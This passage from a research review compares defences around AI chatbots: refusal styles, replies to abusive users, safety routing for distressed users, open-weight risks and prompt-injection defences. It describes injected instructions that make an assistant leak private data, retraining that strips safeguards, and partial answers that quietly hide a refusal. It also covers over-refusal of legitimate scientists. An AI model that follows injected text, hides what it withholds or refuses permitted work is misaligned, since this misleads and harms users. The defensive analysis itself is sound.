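Participants used seven-point scales to rate how helpful, satisfying and transparent each reply was, and how willing they were to use the chatbot again. Every kind of refusal scored lower than full compliance, but partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

The motive had almost no overall effect. The best predictor of a rating was whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. This finding is limited because each participant gave both ratings within moments, and someone annoyed by a reply may well say it was not what they expected.

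The one effect of motive was that participants with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those with a benign one. An operator may not mind annoying people who mean harm, so the benign group's reactions are the better guide to how false alarms affect users. Both groups liked partial compliance best of all the refusals.

### How far the result reaches

Participants liked full compliance best even when they were assigned a malicious motive. The ratings therefore measure how pleasant a reply is to receive, and the operator has to judge its safety separately. The team screened every reply for harmful content, so none of the partial answers in the study could leak anything dangerous. The tests of ALTSTEER showed that partial answers outside the study can.

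The harmless wording of the questions may have exaggerated the dislike of flat refusals. A chatbot looks foolish if it won't tell a classic joke, but few people would be surprised if it refused to give a recipe for poison gas. The dislike probably extends beyond innocent-sounding questions, though, because OpenAI's reviewers also found safe completions more helpful than refusals on prompts about illicit behaviour.

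Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether participants stayed in their roles. Each exchange also ended after one reply, so a participant who got a vague answer could not ask for more detail and discover that the chatbot would not give any.

### What models do instead

Zheng and colleagues then tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models answered two sets of questions, presented with no stated motive, a benign motive or a malicious motive. They changed their replies to suit the motive, but used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal, and least often when the motive was malicious.

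The training signals may be part of the reason. The team had six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge, score all five styles of reply. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several of the models ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. But two gave full compliance the top score on harmful-looking questions, whatever the motive.

These tests predate OpenAI's switch to safe completions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models, most of them newer, responded to 200 harmful prompts. Only 4% of the replies delivered a recognisable part of what the user had asked for. This definition of partial compliance differs from Zheng and colleagues', which covers vague answers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

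The same study found that 77% of the replies did not comply, and 90% of those refused explicitly. Many also helped in another way, with 39% giving some safer information or guidance and 55% offering a different topic or task. Models have therefore become more constructive without hiding their refusals. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in no more than 4%. About 70% of all refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause, which can sound like a criticism of the person asking. The study did not measure how users felt about these replies.

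### An answer that hides its refusal

Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". The user gets what looks like an ordinary answer, but the chatbot has deliberately withheld part of it.

There is a case for answering vaguely. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people use similar tactics to be polite when a request strains a relationship. A vague answer does not accuse anyone of bad intentions and, like Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, gives an attacker few clues about where the limits are.

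Users may rely on a partial answer if they don't know that something is missing. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed. If the chatbot names only one combination, the parent may assume that all other combinations are safe. After an open refusal, they would know to look elsewhere.

User ratings are a poor test of whether a reply is honest about what it withholds, because people can't mark a reply down for concealing something they haven't noticed. In the experiment, users rated partial compliance above a flat refusal even on transparency, although only the flat refusal told them what had happened.

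In a later experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with answers from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons, but a developer who trained a model only on such preferences would reward it for making things up.

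People who often encounter hidden refusals may come to resent them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user said that soft refusals, which redirect the conversation while appearing to continue it, might feel gentler to newcomers but were "camouflaged". She preferred hard refusals because she could tell a safeguard had acted, although she had also found them shaming. This is one person's view, but it comes from long experience that participants in a single-turn study lack.

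None of these studies tested a partial answer that states what it leaves out. Comparing such an answer with Zheng and colleagues' version would show how much of the advantage comes from the information given and how much from hiding the omission. If most of it comes from the information, an operator could disclose the omission and keep most of the advantage.

### Replies to abusive users

Research on insults and sexual harassment provides a different test, because researchers can count whether the user stops.

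For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) wrote 109 typical abusive messages, based on real conversations, and collected 2,441 replies from systems including Alexa, Siri and several research chatbots. They asked 472 crowdworkers, as onlookers, to rate how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and deliberate changes of subject scored 0.41. Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34. The best reply depended on the type of abuse, and after sexual demands raters preferred one that avoided answering directly.

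For *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), Chin, Molefi and Yi had 98 people direct insults, threats or swearing at three voice assistants. One avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic assistant, and the researchers expected those feelings to reduce aggression. But the participants were abusive because the experiment required it. Cercas Curry and Rieser had made the same criticism of a 2019 study by Chin and Yi, and argued for tests with real users.

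Two trials in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public talk to university chatbots, measured how often offensive users were offensive again in the same conversation. The first appears in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020). *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports a larger trial, which collected 13,276 offensive conversations over three months.

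| Chatbot's reply | Offended again, first trial | Offended again, larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance ("I'd rather not talk about that") | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance with the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance with the user's name and a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathy and a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Confrontation and a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
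| Asking why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with the user's name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

In both trials, the most effective reply declined politely, used the person's name and asked about something else, such as their favourite musician. The name seemed to make the difference in the first trial, but in the larger one it had no effect on its own, while changing the topic roughly halved repeat offences. Using the name as well as changing the topic cut them by a further 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The name may not have caused this further drop, because the chatbot could use names only with people who had given them, and those people may have been more cooperative to begin with.

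The larger trial is the better evidence on changing the topic. Users who offended again usually did so in their very next message if the chatbot had not introduced a new topic. Those who stopped offending after a topic change kept chatting for another 12 to 16 turns on average.

These results differ from onlookers' preferences. Raters ranked polite refusals highest, but in the larger trial about 92% of users were offensive again after a polite refusal alone. Changing the subject worked much better, although raters ranked it in the middle, and Mehrabi and colleagues' raters gave non sequiturs low scores for relevance.

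A reply that stops abuse may still be the wrong one. Li, Soylu and Manning note that Alexa has a female voice by default and that most of the abuse was sexual. They warn that if the chatbot moves on without objecting, users may conclude that such behaviour has no consequences. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) also cautions against judging a reply only by how often people offend again.

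The trials also don't show how to deter someone seeking weapons instructions. A bored user may accept an offer to talk about music, but someone who wants those instructions will probably ignore it and rephrase the request. A vague answer might make that person give up, or encourage them to ask for the missing details. Zheng and colleagues' experiment covered only a single turn, so it could not show which of these happens.

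### When refusals keep coming

Explaining a refusal may help less when refusals are more frequent. Nahar and colleagues varied the number of refusals among the 18 answers. When there were two, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for safety refusals, explanations will be least useful to the people who most need them, such as biologists whose questions repeatedly trigger false alarms.

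Opinions can also change after the conversation ends. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, who rated the psychological effects of refusals in mental health scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). They put the short-term effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. Immediate ratings, like those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would miss such a change.

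Other studies from 2026 follow longer conversations but do not measure real users' reactions. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who became increasingly hostile or dismissive of moral concerns. The chatbots' replies often became repetitive or moralising, and these failures grew more common as the conversations escalated. However, the simulated users escalated on a schedule, whatever the chatbot said, so the experiment can't show whether a better reply would have calmed them.

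Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, sent eight current models five messages about a harmless task, each more abusive than the last. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of its 48 conversations. Claude Fable 5 never ended a conversation and always offered to continue, but it did some of the work in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5. Developers have evidently made very different choices, and there is little evidence about which of them leads people to behave better.

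### What a detector can send

Users' dislike of flat refusals is not a reason to avoid detectors, because designers can choose a better replacement reply. Xu and colleagues, for example, used non sequiturs instead of a bland canned reply.

The simplest improvement is to match the reply to the type of flag. A polite objection and a new topic could suit an insult but would be a poor response to someone in distress. A message about self-harm needs a reply that neither abandons nor criticises the person. Current models do not always manage this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that about 40% of refusals in the self-harm category described the request as wrong. The operator can also count the flags in a conversation and stop repeating an explanation the user has already seen.

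For requests that mix safe and dangerous content, the system could have a model write a partial answer. This would give a detection-based defence much of what people like about safe completions, but it would require another model call and a second check for leaks. The partial answer can also include a notice, as Anthropic's fallback replies do, so that the user gets some help and knows that a safeguard intervened.

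## Which defence suits which setting, and when to use both

Some operators cannot maintain a detector, and others cannot retrain the model they use. Operators that can do both still have to consider how much harm one failure would cause and what a wrongly flagged user would lose.

### Hosted models and rare, catastrophic misuse

A company that runs a model on its own computers controls everything between the user and the model. It can check each message, look for repeated attempts from one account, and update a classifier soon after someone finds a jailbreak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how people use the model as standard controls for moderate risks. All three require the developer to control access.

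These conditions favour a detector when the main danger is help with weapons, where even an imperfect classifier can stop a long project.

The company may also have to act before it knows how dangerous its model is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to obtain such weapons. A separate classifier suits this uncertainty because the company can start by blocking too much and narrow the block later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

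A model with good safety training should still have the detector, because training alone is not enough. Some biology jailbreaks worked on GPT-6 Astra when it had no outside classifiers.

### Models that anyone can download

People who download an open-weight model, whose weights are published, can leave out any safety classifier that comes with it. Tse and colleagues still see some value in including one because it can prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards. Any lasting protection against a determined attacker has to be in the model itself.

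Trained refusals are harder to remove than a classifier, but often not by much. An attacker can train the model further on a small number of harmful examples, and can even prompt the safety-trained model to write them. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights) or fewer consistently undid earlier safeguards, including ones designed to resist tampering. A company can also weaken refusals by accident when it trains the model further on harmless data.

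The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers pose the main risk with those models. But one successful attacker can share the altered model with many others.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model with little dangerous knowledge to reveal. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A keyword filter flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In one version, the team removed every flagged document. In another, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Because this form of detection happens before training,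 people who download the model cannot switch it off.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous subject but no worse on unrelated tasks. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

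Filtering is also better suited to dangerous knowledge than to offensive language, because most users can do without dangerous knowledge, while a model has to see offensive language to learn how to answer it.

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to decide carefully when to publish them. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI co-wrote. While a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can protect it with detectors.

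### Companies that rent a model

A shop or bank that builds an assistant on another company's model usually cannot retrain that model or read its activations. Without that access, it cannot use probes or steering, but it can still filter the model's inputs and outputs and put instructions in its prompt. The provider's safety training still applies, so the shop or bank's own filter is most useful for rules specific to its business, such as a ban on giving investment advice.

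Defensive instructions are easy to add. But *BASIS* (2026), a paper about hostile instructions hidden in text, points out that the effect of these defences depends on the model, the task and the attack, and that there is no warning when they fail.

The best filter depends on what the company can tolerate. Wang and colleagues ranked their 13 guardrail setups on Llama 3 by a single score that gave equal weight to attack success, the share of attacks the filter missed, false alarms, delay and memory use. Prompt Guard came first even though it missed about 60% of attacks, because it was fast, needed little memory and raised few false alarms. GuardReasoner, when it checked only the user's message, had the lowest attack success rate but came last overall.

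A shop whose assistant only tracks parcels might reasonably follow that ranking, but a company whose assistant answers questions about medicines should give much more weight to missed attacks.

### Social chat and people in distress

People use social chat for the conversation itself, so a model trained to respond to what they wrote is usually better than a detector that substitutes a canned reply. A detector can still be adequate if its replacement reply suits the message.

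A canned reply is much riskier when somebody is in distress, because a fixed refusal could seem like rejection.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that the change followed incidents in which ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions, and that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

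Testing began in late September. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides separately for each message and that any switch is temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI's system, like Anthropic's fallback system, uses a detector to choose which model answers. Anthropic switches to a less capable model to limit what an attacker can learn, while OpenAI switches to a model it expects to respond more carefully.

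OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress and released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the following results.

| Subject | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fewer unsatisfactory replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test: earlier GPT-5 | Automated test: updated GPT-5 |
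|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

These results do not isolate the effect of routing, because OpenAI had also retrained the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The clinicians' comparison best indicates what switching models might achieve, since someone who had chosen GPT-4o could now receive a reply from a newer model. But the clinicians assessed the updated default model, which may not have been the one that answered routed messages. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

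The automated scores call for more caution because OpenAI used the same written descriptions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its progress.

Many paying users objected to the routing. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn it off or easily tell when it had happened. One complained of "silent overrides". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found similar complaints, including one that safety updates were blocking conversations the user had been having safely for months.

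The routing also became an issue in a campaign to keep GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users called the model's successors "cold" and "robotic". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 20.85% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing, safety mechanisms and other changes, and 19.82% asked for more control over the choice of model.

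The posts do not show how common these views were among ChatGPT users, because people used the hashtag to defend GPT-4o. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results. People whom the routing helped through a crisis may have been less likely to post about it.

A notice on every switched reply would address the complaint about secrecy but not the one about choice. It might also make a distressed person feel judged, so OpenAI would need to test the wording with people who have had such conversations.

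### Hostile instructions in web pages and files

An assistant that reads web pages, emails or files may encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. A page the user wants summarised might contain instructions to abandon the summary and email the user's private data to a stranger. Refusing to summarise the page would deny help to the user, who is the victim of the attack.

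*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu et al., 2023) divides defences into detection and prevention, a distinction researchers still use. Detection checks whether a text contains an injection. Prevention aims to complete the user's task despite any injection, for example by paraphrasing the text or repeating the user's request after it.

Liu and colleagues describe a detector that first tests the text on a model. It prompts the model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the reply does not contain the code, the model has probably followed the text instead, so the detector flags the text.

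Discarding flagged text can mean losing a lot of useful content. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that rejects an entire 50-page financial report because of one injected sentence. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could make any document unusable by adding a sentence that triggers the detector.

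Some newer systems remove only the injection. PromptArmor asks a guard model to quote the suspicious passage, then deletes it, as *MetaPI* (2026) explains. Datta and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate a guard model too. Their own system, SONAR, uses a model that judges only whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and so cannot carry out instructions. It works as follows:

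1. SONAR compares each sentence with the user's request and picks out those that fit it worst, along with any obvious commands.
2. It adds neighbouring sentences that also fit badly.
3. It adds nearby sentences that are closely linked in meaning to the suspicious ones.
4. It deletes all of these and gives the remaining text to the assistant.

With Llama 3 8B as the assistant, fewer than 2% of injections succeeded for each of four types of attack. When SONAR deleted only the sentences from the first step and left the neighbouring and linked sentences in place, the success rate for one type of attack rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

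SONAR normally deletes at least one sentence even from a harmless document. These deletions reduced the share of tasks completed properly by about 4 percentage points on average across five models. SONAR was much less effective on programming tasks, where 15% of injections succeeded and the assistant completed only 44.7% of the users' tasks.

An attacker can also damage the user's task without taking control. In one attack designed to defeat SONAR, almost no injections succeeded, but the score for completing the user's task fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.67–0.69.

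The main alternative is to train the assistant on a mix of clean and contaminated text so that it ignores injected instructions. This approach preserves the whole document. *LongPIBench* (2026) describes one such model, Meta SecAlign, as widely regarded as the state of the art.

Datta and colleagues found that earlier tests had overstated the protection from a related method, SecAlign. Those tests usually checked only whether the assistant's reply began with the attacker's task. When the team checked the whole reply, the simplest injections succeeded 38% of the time. The model often began correctly and followed the attacker's instruction later, much as ordinary safety training can protect only the opening of a reply. The team was promoting a rival method, but its stricter test is more realistic because an assistant can still do harm, such as leaking private data, after it finishes the user's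 task.

Prevention also often fails when the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. According to *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), assistants typically load these descriptions as trusted instructions, not as outside text. A detector that reads only the description can miss a command disguised as a normal tool requirement. The paper therefore proposes comparing the description with what the tool's code does.

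Stopping the assistant makes more sense when it is about to do something irreversible. MELON, another system described in *MetaPI*, runs each step again without the user's request. If the assistant still proposes much the same action, the instruction probably came from the text it was reading, so the system cancels the action and ends the task. An assistant that only summarises documents can usually rely on removal and training, but one that can send money or delete files should also have a way to stop.

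### Using both

An operator can use a much more sensitive detector if flagged messages get a careful answer instead of being blocked. OpenAI says conversations about mental health emergencies are so rare that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of them. It estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Suppose a strict detector finds 30 of those 50 messages and wrongly flags 10 others, while a more sensitive one finds 45 and wrongly flags 1,000. If each flag triggered a fixed crisis message, the second detector would interrupt about 1,000 more people to reach 15 more who need help. If each flag instead led to a more careful answer to the person's question, most of those 1,000 people would lose little. These rates are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a missed case is serious and a careful answer is safe.

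*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI extended this approach in May 2026. A model trained in safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. This can help it recognise a danger that no single conversation reveals.

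OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. It did not give the underlying rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A false note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious.

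A careful answer is less suitable for weapons questions, because it may leak useful details and an attacker can keep asking for more. For these questions, an operator could set two thresholds, so that a moderate detector score triggers a safe completion and a high score triggers a block.

A detector can also flag cases where the generator is likely to fail. *BASIS* uses a probe to predict whether the assistant would obey an injected instruction. If the assistant would probably ignore the instruction, the system does not need to refuse. This reduces unnecessary refusals, but depends on the probe being accurate.

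*AgentWatcher* (2026) also recommends combining detection with prevention, but warns that existing detectors become much less effective as text gets longer. An assistant that reads long files may therefore depend more on its training. Combining the two defences helps only if they tend to miss different attacks.

Verified access, such as Anthropic's programmes for security professionals and life sciences organisations, can reduce false alarms for people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose 1,000 people ask advanced questions about viruses, and 10 of them intend harm. If identity checks approve 90% of the 990 legitimate users and only one attacker, attackers make up about 0.1% of the approved group, compared with 1% of the original 1,000. The operator can then justify blocking fewer requests from the approved group.

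The operator should still keep the model's safety training and some monitoring, because an attacker might steal an approved account. The 99 legitimate users who failed the checks, perhaps students or independent researchers, would face as many false alarms as before.

| Setting | Preferred defence | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model facing rare, catastrophic misuse | Detector around a safety-trained model | The operator controls access and can update the detector quickly | False alarms for scientists and security professionals |
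| Downloadable weights | Filtered training data and safety training | Users can leave out an added classifier | Retraining can undo refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights |
| Rented model | Filters and instructions | The company usually cannot change the model | Delay, false alarms and dependence on the provider's training |
| Social chat | Trained reply, or a detector with a suitable replacement | People come for the conversation | Training effort, or interruptions from false alarms |
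| People in distress | Sensitive detector that triggers a careful reply | A canned reply can itself cause harm | Users may resent a change they did not choose |
| Assistant reading other people's text | Removal of injections and training to ignore them, with a stop before irreversible actions | Discarding the text loses the user's task | Lost sentences and missed injections |
| Professional work on dangerous subjects | Verified access with fewer blocks | Approved users are less likely to be attackers | Identity checks exclude some legitimate users |
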